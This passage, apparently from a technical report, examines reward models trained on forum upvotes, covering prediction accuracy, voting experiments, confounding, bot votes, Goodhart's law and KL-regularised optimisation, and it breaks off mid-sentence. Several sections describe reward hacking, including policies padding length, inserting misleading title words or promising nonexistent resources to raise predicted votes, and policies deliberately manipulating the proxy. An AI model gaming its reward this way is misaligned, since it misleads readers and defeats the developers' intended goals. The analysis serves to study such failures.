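Some of the most accurate models for predicting votes gain little from the text of a comment. Zayats and Ostendorf trained models on about four million comments from three subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), using the time of posting, the comment's place in the thread and the number of replies. They evaluated the models by F1 score, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes the model found. Without the words, a simple network that processed each comment separately scored 53.2, 48.3 and 46.6 out of 100 on the three subreddits. With the words, it scored 52.8, 50.7 and 47.4.

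The full model, which also passed information between neighbouring comments, gained two or three points from the words. But it still used the replies, which no reward model has. *The Language of Approval* (2025) predicts Reddit scores using only features available at the time of posting, as a reward model must.

Sahu and colleagues' benchmark shows how much this restriction reduces accuracy. It covers Bluesky and three subreddits, and in one setting the models receive only the opening post, its author's follower count and the time of day. The table converts the errors of their best model into the factor by which a prediction is typically off. The last column gives this factor when the model also receives the early replies.

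| Community | Opening post only | With early replies | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 3.1 | 2.6 | 20 minutes |
| r/AMA (question-and-answer sessions) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 60 minutes |
| r/Gaming | 9.5 | 7.5 | 90 minutes |
| r/Futurology | 9.4 | 5.3 | 180 minutes |

The two settings are not perfectly matched because the researchers excluded threads that had ended by the close of the observation period. The first column is still the relevant one for a policy's drafts. An error factor of nine is less serious if scores in that community also vary enormously, but a predictor with that much error could easily rank two similar drafts in the wrong order.

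Removing the text raised the error on likes by 16.5 per cent in r/Gaming and r/Futurology, more than removing any other input did. On Bluesky, large language models did worse than the benchmark's specialised network for every prediction target, whether prompted or fine-tuned.

*OmniTrend* (2026) models the attractiveness of the content in one module and how many people are likely to see it in another. A team could use the content module alone as a reward, but this would work only if the fitting had correctly separated the votes due to content from those due to exposure. That separation is hard because popular topics also get more exposure.

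Dubach predicted hits from titles alone. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen non-hit, where guessing gives 0.5. A small language model fitted to 90,000 Hacker News posts reached 0.654, and his final model, based on the larger RoBERTa, reached 0.685. Among the tenth of posts with the highest model scores, 62 per cent were hits, about 1.9 times the rate for random picks.

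That ratio implies that about a third of his test posts were hits. Most Hacker News submissions get only a few points, so his sample probably had a much higher share of hits than the site does. The test also compared titles of different stories, so the AUC of 0.685 could come largely from predicting which subjects the forum's users like. It does not measure how well the model would choose between two titles for the same story.

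Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and found that training a separate model for each subreddit worked slightly better than training one for all of them, with best AUCs of 0.74 and 0.73 respectively. Adding the comment being replied to to the input raised a fine-tuned language model's AUC by 0.06, to as much as 0.71. These figures would be lower on unfiltered comments, because the researchers had removed those with middling scores, which are the hardest to classify.

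Language models given no vote data did poorly. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62. With plain instructions, prompted models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments the communities had valued. They tended to classify short jokes and casual swearing as low effort. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so this gap may have changed.

### Testing on later posts

Dubach nearly published a better score, 0.714, which he got by combining RoBERTa with SBERT, a model that represents sentences so that similar ones lie close together. But he had split the posts into training and test sets at random. People often post the same news to Hacker News several times under similar titles, so a test title could have a near-duplicate in the training set, and SBERT was very good at matching them.

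Dubach then fitted the models to posts from 2022 to early 2024 and tested them on posts from late 2024 onwards. The AUC fell to 0.693, a loss of about a tenth of the margin over guessing. The best weight for SBERT fell from 0.35 to 0.10, so most of its apparent contribution had come from recognising stories it had effectively seen before. He dropped SBERT and regularised RoBERTa more strongly. RoBERTa's AUC on the training data fell from 0.803 to 0.727, while the result on later posts hardly changed.

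This kind of leakage matters more for a reward model than for most forecasts, because readers will see the policy's texts after the archive ends. A model that has memorised which news did well in 2023 will keep rewarding titles that resemble it. Splitting the data at random hides this problem. Zayats and Ostendorf assigned whole threads at random, and Goyal and colleagues also ignored dates when splitting their data, because their comments covered only about nine months. Their models could be somewhat less accurate on future comments.

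Gao et al. and Fein et al. both separated their training and test data by date. Gao et al. trained on Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012 and tested on comments from 2013. In LitBench, the dataset from Fein et al., all training stories date from before 2023 and all test stories from 2023 or later.

### Comparing replies in the same thread

Replies to the same Reddit post are closer to the data needed to update a policy, since they are different texts for the same input. But early replies collect more votes because more people see them, so comparing their scores directly would partly measure how early each was posted.

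Gao and colleagues at Microsoft dealt with this by pairing replies only if they answered the same comment, appeared within an hour of each other and differed in score by a set minimum. They fitted a model, DialogRPT, to 40.7 million such pairs. It picked the reply with more net upvotes in 68.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 53.1 per cent for choosing by length alone and 57.1 per cent for averaging the past success of the words in each reply. When the model ranked all the replies to a comment, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.295 with the true one.

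The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2022) is stricter. It contains 385,000 pairs of answers from 18 question-and-answer subreddits, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was posted later. That answer had less time to collect votes, so longer exposure can't explain its lead. A language model with 3 billion parameters, fitted to these pairs, picked the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and between 65 and 80 per cent in individual subreddits. The dataset's creators warn that a model fitted to one community predicts poorly in an unrelated one, for example from cooking to cars, and that voters can see the current score and may follow it.

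Fein and colleagues applied the same rule to r/WritingPrompts, where people post short stories in response to a shared prompt. They kept pairs in which each story had at least 10 upvotes and the two counts differed by at least 25 per cent. The longer story had more upvotes in 65 per cent of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The final training set had 43,827 pairs, and the best model fitted to it agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of 2,480 test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models they tested without fitting, agreed on 73 per cent.

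They also used a smaller model to measure the effect of the filtering. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about which story came later, accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. With over a million pairs that followed the timing rule but had no correction for length, it levelled off at 70 per cent, and the model usually preferred the longer story. A policy trained against that model would probably have learned to write longer stories. These datasets were nine times and more than twenty times the size of the fully filtered one, but the extra data did not make up for a known bias in the votes.

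Because the timing rule always makes the later text the winner, a model may gain accuracy by detecting signs of lateness, such as a remark about the other answers. This seems more likely for advice than for fiction. The one-hour window that Gao's team used avoids this problem but only partly removes the advantage of being early.

Even a perfect model would get many pairs wrong. Suppose one text deserves 65 per cent more votes than another, a difference of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and luck shifts each text's log vote count with a standard deviation of 1.11. The better text then wins only about 62 per cent of the time. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the researchers leave out. The Stanford dataset's creators recommend plotting accuracy against the ratio of the two scores, and they found that training only on pairs with a ratio of at least two improved accuracy on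 closer pairs as well.

These results are respectable for the field. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, puts the usual maximum accuracy for reward models fitted to commissioned judgements at 60 to 75 per cent. But it mainly argues that such accuracy need not carry over to the policy. Developers fit the reward model to agree with held-out comparisons, then optimise the policy against its scores, and neither step guarantees that the policy will do well on the measures people care about. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls accuracy on reward-model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy".

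### Relevance, truth and machine-written text

Gao and colleagues tested DialogRPT's upvote model by having it score a real reply to a comment and a random reply from elsewhere on Reddit. It gave the real reply the higher score 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The training pairs, like Corbitt's archive, contained few or no mismatched texts, so the model was not trained to recognise whether a reply fits the comment.

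Comparing texts within a thread prevents a reward model from getting credit for recognising popular topics. It doesn't train the model to give low scores to texts unrelated to their prompts, so a policy could still find an all-purpose reply that scores well on any prompt.

To remedy this, Gao's team trained a separate classifier to tell real replies from random ones and from replies written by a language model. It scored the real reply above the random one 86.4 per cent of the time. They then multiplied its output by the scores from their feedback models, which covered upvotes, the number of direct replies and the length of the conversation that followed. Five judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. The feedback models alone matched the judges' preferences 62.9 per cent of the time, and adding the classifier raised this to 79.2 per cent. For machine-written text, checking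 whether a reply was fitting and human-like probably helped more than a better model of popularity would have.

Truth is harder to check from the text. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes that they love NLP (natural language processing). DialogRPT gives the reply "Me too!" an upvote score of 0.17, and it gives an offer of a free textbook, with a link, 0.61. The score falls only slightly without the link. The model can't open links, so an offer of a textbook that doesn't exist would presumably score just as high.

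Dubach found that titles beginning with "I built" also score highly, as they do on Hacker News, where people like to see what others have made. A policy trained against his model could learn to use those words in the title of an article about somebody else's work. According to its creators, the Stanford dataset's preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources.

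All these models learned from text that people wrote, but Fein and colleagues also tested theirs on machine-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their model to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and showed these pairs to 46 paid readers. The readers preferred the story the model rated best 57 per cent of the time and the one it rated worst 41 per cent. Individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, so this result is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent on Reddit stories. Still, the margin was modest, even though choosing between the extremes of 64 candidates should have been easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories.

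## Experiments on voting: what a count measures

People can vote only for posts they see. If n people see a post and a share s of them vote for it, the count is the product of the two, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$v=n\,s,\qquad \log v=\log n+\log s .$$

The number n is the post's *exposure*. Better wording can raise s, but exposure depends largely on the time of posting, the competing posts and the site's ranking, none of which the policy controls. It also depends on earlier votes, because most forums move popular posts up the page, where more people see them.

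Suppose two posts each start with 100 readers, a reader of either post has a 5 per cent chance of upvoting it, and each vote lifts the post enough to bring in 18 more readers. Those 18 readers cast 0.9 votes on average, which bring in more readers, so each early vote leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 votes, including itself. Each post should get about five votes from its first 100 readers, but one could easily get eight and the other two by chance. They would then finish with 80 and 20 votes on average, although readers like them equally. A reward model fitted to log votes would receive targets 1.39 apart for the two posts.

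The same feedback also magnifies real differences, so it can make a count more sensitive to quality as well as noisier. If 5.25 per cent of readers would vote for a post, instead of 5 per cent, each vote leads to 0.945 more, and the expected total is 95 instead of 50. A post that is 5 per cent more appealing therefore gets 91 per cent more votes.

### What one early vote does

A post with an early upvote may do well because it is good, so researchers have to cast votes at random to measure the effect of the vote itself. The best-known experiment of this kind took place on a news site similar to Reddit, where researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that an added upvote made the first reader 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment too, and raised final ratings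 by 25 per cent on average.

An added downvote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed it while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. The team found little evidence that the added votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

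Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, repeated the experiment on Reddit and extended it to posts. They note that the earlier site ordered comments by time, so an added vote could not move a comment up the page as it could on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program took a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same for comments. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

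| Random vote | Effect on 93,019 posts | Effect on 96,486 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.02% | no reliable gain |
| Downvote | −5.15% | −37.4% |

The large loss for downvoted comments contradicts the earlier result. Reddit's ranking may explain it, since the site showed only the top 200 comments by default and a comment that fell behind early might never recover. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that delaying the vote by up to an hour generally made no difference. This fits less well with the idea that early votes attract later ones, because a vote should then matter more if it comes sooner.

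An 11 per cent gain is 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, far less than the typical error of 1.11 in Corbitt's predictor. One stray vote therefore accounts for little of the luck in a vote count, although a real post is subject to many such accidents.

A more recent experiment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, shows that upvotes can increase exposure. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions in 2022 and compared them with untreated ones, 22,856 questions in all. The upvotes added about 12 views to an average of 75 and raised the chance of an answer by 8.9 percentage points, from 55.8 per cent. A second upvote had no detectable further effect. More untreated questions disappeared before the follow-up, which left the groups slightly unequal, but the chance of an answer still rose by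 7.9 points among questions that had none at the start.

### The same songs in eight worlds

A post has only one history, so its vote count can't show how differently the voting might have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories for the same songs. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

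In the team's first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts could influence people but not change a song's position. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds when people could see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

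The songs and the type of participant were the same in each world, so nobody could have predicted these differences from knowledge of either. This limits how accurate any model that reads only the text of a post can be, however large its archive. The experiment did not measure that limit for Hacker News or Reddit. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

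In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity then began to become real. But the reversal did not last across the market as a whole, so the misleading counts could not completely override listeners' own judgment of the songs.

It matters whether visible counts change what people look at or what they like. In a 2012 analysis of the music data, Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people played but not whether they then downloaded them. In the equation above, that is an effect on n rather than s. Muchnik's team found an effect on opinion as well, but their participants were judging comments, which take seconds to read, and other people's approval may sway judgments of comments more easily than judgments of songs.

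### How closely counts follow appeal

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to measure the distortion on real forums. He defined a post's quality as the number of votes it would get if every post were shown to the same number of users, with scores hidden. This defines quality as appeal, so a false but appealing story would count as high quality.

He first compared Hacker News stories that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the site's main ranking, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such a story started on the first, second or third page depended mainly on the other stories in the ranking at that moment. The median final score was 35 for stories that started on the first page, 5 for the second and 4 for the third.

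To estimate quality, Stoddard recorded each story's position and votes every ten minutes for about two weeks and fitted the model

$$v_i^t\sim\mathrm{Poisson}\Bigl(\exp\bigl(q_i+p_i^t+\beta_{\text{age}}\,\mathrm{age}_i^t+\beta_{\text{score}}\log S_i^t\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here *v* is the number of new votes for story *i* in interval *t*, *q* its quality, *p* the effect of its current position and *S* the score that readers could see. Stories move up and down the ranking, which lets the model separate *q* from *p*. Stoddard tested the method on the music experiment by fitting a version of it to the eight worlds with visible counts and using it to predict downloads in the world without them. The predictions were too low by a roughly constant factor but otherwise very close.

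The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on five subreddits, compared with 0.57 in the music experiment. Mediocre posts seldom became the most popular, and good ones seldom ended with low scores. On Hacker News, quality was less strongly correlated with estimated views, at 0.49. Weaker stories got attention, but readers who saw them tended not to upvote.

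These correlations probably overstate how well voting works. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the final score, so some luck affects both numbers. He also had to leave out posts that vanished early. Only 1,500 of the about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News during those two weeks reached the main ranking.

Many of the missing posts may have been good. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites a finding by Gilbert that Reddit users overlooked 52 per cent of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Those links became popular only after people submitted them again. An archive keeps the failed submissions too, so a reward model fitted to it is trained on very different vote counts for the same content, such as one and a thousand.

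Votes can still help readers find better writing. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* describes a 2017 experiment on large public Facebook pages in which researchers chose at random whether to order comments by recency or by the feedback they had received. When feedback determined the order, readers saw higher-quality comments and wrote better replies.

### From a correlation to a cause

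A reward model learns which texts went with many votes. The policy then changes the text and leaves everything else as it was. In the notation of causal inference, the regression estimates the first of these quantities, while the policy needs the second:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log v\mid y]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}[\log v\mid do(y)] .$$

When a third factor, a *confounder*, affects both the wording and the votes, the average outcome among posts that happened to have text *y* differs from the average outcome if someone gave *y* to posts regardless of their circumstances.

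Posting time is one example. Suppose three times as many people read a forum in the morning, and companies tend to announce products then. Authors post 80 per cent of titles beginning with "Introducing" in the morning, but only 30 per cent of other titles. Even if the word has no effect on readers, those titles will average 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55 more in log votes, so the reward model will predict 73 per cent more votes for them. A policy can then raise its reward by adding "Introducing" to every title without changing the real votes.

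Author reputation works the same way when well-known authors share a style, and so does the news cycle when a product's name attracts votes only during its launch week.

Luck does less harm than confounding. If herding lifts some posts and sinks others regardless of their wording, the errors tend to average out over 100,000 posts, and more data is enough to correct the reward model. More data doesn't correct confounding, because the error always favours the same words. The reward model fits that error more precisely as the archive grows, and optimisation then trains the policy to use those words more often.

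Analysts can adjust for known confounders. *The Language of Approval* does this for posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. It compares highly upvoted posts with low-scoring ones from the same subreddit and day, and adjusts for the hour, the age of the author's account and the author's recent scores. After these adjustments, newcomers still had about 6 per cent lower odds of a high score. The odds were 40 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in readability, and about 30 per cent lower for posts with many questions.

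Such estimates have a causal meaning only if nothing unrecorded affects both wording and votes, an assumption the paper acknowledges it can't test. An attached picture or a link from another forum could easily affect both. Adjusting for an author's past scores can also overcorrect, since the author may have earned them by writing well.

Comparing posts by the same person controls for anything about that person that stays constant, including traits nobody recorded. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 559,149 LinkedIn posts. An author's posts with a link received 17 per cent less engagement (reactions and comments together) than their posts without one. A text generator trained on these counts might therefore learn to leave out links to its sources. The comparison can't show why posts with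 links did worse. Readers may dislike links, or LinkedIn may show those posts to fewer people.

Pairing replies from the same thread and time window, as Gao's team did, removes most of the effect of the news cycle and some of the effect of timing. It doesn't remove the effect of author reputation, and a lucky early vote can still leave two equally good replies with different counts.

Another correction gives the model the post's position as an input during fitting and sets it to the same value for every draft during scoring. Bing has used position in this way for advertisements. The method needs a record of each post's position over time, which an archive of final counts lacks. Holding position constant also leaves out one benefit of good wording, which is that it wins early votes and so improves the post's position. The resulting score is therefore closer to s than to the total count, and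 s is usually the better measure for choosing between two titles.

Random exposure is the most dependable of these corrections for placement. If a site shows posts in random order and hides their scores, position can't depend on wording or on luck in earlier voting. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random ordering gave the least biased ratings but could leave people looking at a lot of uninteresting material. Random order also doesn't make the texts comparable, since well-known authors still write differently from newcomers. To measure the effect of wording alone, a site has to show different wordings of the same item to randomly chosen readers.

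### Whose approval the count records

Even perfectly corrected votes come only from the people who chose to vote. On Stack Overflow, users must earn reputation points before they can vote. The untreated questions in the experiment there averaged 75 views after four weeks and a net score of −0.03. On Reddit, few users look at new submissions, and those who do decide what the others will see.

Voters also differ between communities, and writers adapt to them. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, found that people spent more of their time in a subreddit after their comments there received replies. An archive from one forum therefore contains writing by people the forum has encouraged, with votes from people who like it enough to stay. It gives a reward model little information about what anyone else would think of the writing.

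Different forms of approval are also associated with different features of a text. *The Language of Approval* compares free upvotes with awards, which Reddit users paid for. Mentions of money were associated with more awards but did not reliably predict upvotes. Frequent adverbs were associated with high scores but slightly fewer awards. On LinkedIn, asking readers to comment was associated with roughly 60 per cent more comments but only 8 per cent more reactions.

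People can respond to a post for reasons other than approval. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people. Opposing comments raised reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15 to 43 per cent. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to the organisation. A model fitted to those reactions would have treated the posts as more successful when the discussion was hurting the organisation's cause. It also couldn't have predicted the increase from the posts alone, because the comments produced it.

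### Machine-written posts and automated votes

Archives of recent votes increasingly include votes for machine-written text. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for such text in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024, counting only long passages that their detector classified with high confidence. Machine-written text was rare overall but reached 9 per cent in some communities in some months. It scored similarly to human writing from the same subreddit and month, and occasionally higher.

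Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author and found that engagement was 1.5 per cent higher for each 0.1 increase in an AI detector's score, which runs from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4 per cent of this association. Length alone accounted for 59.9 per cent, and having fewer links for 34.0 per cent. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from simple habits that a policy could learn to exaggerate, rather than from better ideas. Authors may also use AI more for the posts they care most about, and comparing posts by the same author would not correct for this.

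These posts provide human votes on machine-written text, which older archives lack. Including them in the reward model's training data therefore reduces the distribution shift between the archive and the policy's drafts.

Automated voters are a more serious problem. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of posts and 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes on Moltbook, where AI agents post and vote. The figure for posts is unremarkable, since Stoddard cites an estimate that over half of Reddit links get at most one upvote. But a reward model could learn very little about what makes a good reply when so few comments have upvotes.

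On forums meant for people, automated votes often serve somebody's interests. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that Reddit is among the sources AI chatbots cite most often, which gives marketers a reason to promote their products there. By July 2026, Reddit was removing nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Digg, a recently relaunched rival, closed its new site in March 2026. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, mainly blamed bots, and The Daily Dot quotes him as saying that a site loses its foundation when nobody can trust its votes.

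Marketers buy fake votes for promotional posts, so the votes that escape detection bias a reward model toward promotional writing rather than just adding noise. Comparing posts from the same thread or hour doesn't correct this, because one of the two posts may owe its lead to bought votes.

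## Theory: why maximising a predictor differs from predicting

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to all kinds of measures, usually in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An archive of votes contains regularities linking wording to popularity. A reward model only has to describe these regularities, but a text generator trained to maximise the model's predictions changes its writing to exploit them.

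### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and all of them can occur with upvotes.

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If an editor reposts last month's ten most popular stories, the stories will probably get fewer votes the second time, because luck contributed to their original totals.

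In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the relationship seen in the training data no longer holds. The fitted model may be too simple. For example, if titles with one number do better than titles with none, a reward model may score a title with six numbers higher still. The relationship itself may also change, for example when readers who enjoy an occasional excited title start flagging an account that posts nothing else.

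*Causal* Goodhart arises when designers act on something that correlates with votes but doesn't cause them, such as the word "Introducing" in the earlier example of product announcements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative.

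*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as marketers who buy votes for promotional posts. *Scaling Laws* also puts policies that deliberately manipulate the proxy in this category, but sets them aside because the models of 2022 were too weak to do it. Models have become far more capable since then.

### Selecting on error

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each title's proxy reward M is its true value G plus an error,

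$$M=G+\xi ,$$

where G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designers draw n titles and keep the one with the highest M.

| Titles drawn | Winner's average proxy reward | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The proxy reward M has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest M among 100 samples averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. The true value and the error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that average.

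The winning title is worse than its score suggests, but it is still much better than a typical title, and drawing more titles keeps improving it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this overestimation as the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. If all the titles were equally good, the winner's whole lead would be error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives that lead as the error's standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It also cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01, because the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the value most.

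It is tempting to conclude that noisy votes make a vote predictor dangerous to maximise, but that doesn't follow. The calculation above selects on the noisy number itself, as the editor does when reposting last month's most popular stories. A reward model outputs a prediction, which regression has already shrunk towards the average. Suppose the model returned exactly the average log votes for each text in its context:

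$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}[\log v\mid x,y].$$

For texts like those in the archive, even its highest scores would then be right on average. In the example, the correct prediction of G is half of M. For the highest-scoring of 100 titles, the predicted and true values would both average 1.77. The designers would choose the same title as before, but its score would no longer be misleading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes".

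Luck in individual votes therefore matters mainly because it makes the right function harder to learn. A real reward model is fitted to a finite archive, so its scores are too high for some texts and too low for others, and maximisation favours the texts it overrates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality. For a maximum, the inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_y \hat r(y)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\max_y\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat r(y)\bigr].$$

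Even if each title's estimate is right on average over many possible archives, the highest estimate from any one archive tends to be too high.

Good average accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that estimated models can predict large benefits that do not exist, even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated, fitted to randomised data and evaluated on a separate sample. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that evaluated decision rules, and all but two relied on the flawed method.

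In *Lecture 9*, Lambert relays three sources of error from John Schulman, who co-wrote *Scaling Laws*. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences (approximation), it may fit accidents of its training data (estimation), and the policy may be trained too hard against it (optimisation). A larger archive mostly helps with estimation error. Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but badly on new data of the same kind. An over-optimised policy can get high scores from the reward model on new data too, because the scores no longer reflect what the designers want.

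### Distribution shift

Regression minimises the average squared error over the archive, and errors on a rare kind of text add little to that average. Suppose one title in 10,000 announces a spectacular but invented event, and the reward model overrates such titles by 5 log units, a factor of about 148. This adds only 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error, which would have been too small to notice in Corbitt's predictor, whose mean squared error was about 1.23. But if a policy writes only such titles, the reward model overrates its output by an average of 5 log units.

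The general relationship follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let q be the distribution of texts in the archive, π the distribution the policy writes, and e the reward model's error on each text, leaving out the luck in its votes. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,q)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{q}[e^2]},\qquad 1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{2}\right].$$

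The first factor measures the distribution shift using the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the square of how much more often a text appears in the policy's output than in the archive. The second factor is the error that a test on archived posts would estimate. In the example, the policy writes the spectacular titles 10,000 times as often as people did, so the first factor is 100. The second is √0.0025 = 0.05, and their product is 5, which is exactly the policy's error.

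Testing on held-out posts from the same forum doesn't reveal the problem, because those posts contain the same tiny share of spectacular titles. The exact conditional average would not have this error, but an archive gives regression little information about texts that people rarely write, and none about texts that nobody has posted, such as a title on the wrong article.

### What the KL penalty does to probabilities

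The KL penalty limits this shift, and the standard objective has an exact solution that shows by how much. For a given article, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt* of the reference model. The proof takes one line. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

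$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, the best choice is π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula.

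If the reward is the natural logarithm of predicted votes, written v̂, the exponential simplifies:

$$e^{\log \hat v/\beta}=\hat v^{\,1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies each title's original probability by its predicted votes raised to the power 1/β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the resulting ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs. If two titles are equally likely under the reference model, but one is predicted to get 100 points and the other 10, the ratio depends heavily on β and on the form of the reward.

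| Reward | β | How much likelier the 100-point title becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural log of votes | 1 | 10 times |
| Natural log of votes | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Natural log of votes | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |
| Base-10 log of votes | 1 | 2.7 times |
| Raw votes | 1 | e⁹⁰, or about 10³⁹ times |

A β that works for one reward may therefore be useless for another. The value of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used with their reward would barely restrain a policy rewarded with log votes. Changing from natural to base-10 logarithms alters the policy, even though the predictions are identical, unless the designers also divide β by 2.3. Adding a constant to every score for an article does not change the policy, because Z(x) absorbs it.

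No value of β makes raw counts equivalent to logarithms. Setting β to 39 restores the tenfold advantage of 100 points over 10, but it also makes a 1,090-point title ten times as likely as a 1,000-point one, though readers would hardly notice the difference. A 20-point title becomes only 29 per cent more likely than a 10-point one.

To choose β, it helps to know how much the scores vary among drafts for one article. If the predicted log votes of the reference model's titles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's average score is s²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from that model is s²/(2β²). With s = 0.3, the typical predicted count rises by 9 per cent at β = 1. It rises 2.5-fold at β = 0.1, with a divergence of 4.5, and sixfold at β = 0.05, with a divergence of 18. At β = 0.05, the average title scores six standard deviations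 above the reference model's average. The reference model would write a title that scores that high about once in a billion attempts, so neither an archive nor a test on ordinary drafts could show whether the predicted gain is real.

Changing the shape of a reward has a similar effect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) used a transformation that flattens the reward once an output is already good. A smaller penalty coefficient β then produced the same divergence, because the policy had less to gain by moving further. Developers comparing runs with different rewards should therefore compare the divergences the policies reached rather than their values of β.

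GRPO complicates this, since it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. The base of the logarithm then makes no difference, but raw counts still give different relative gaps between the titles' rewards than logarithms do. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach.

The same solution gives a precise condition for over-optimisation. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. For one article, the true objective g changes along the path of optimal policies at the rate

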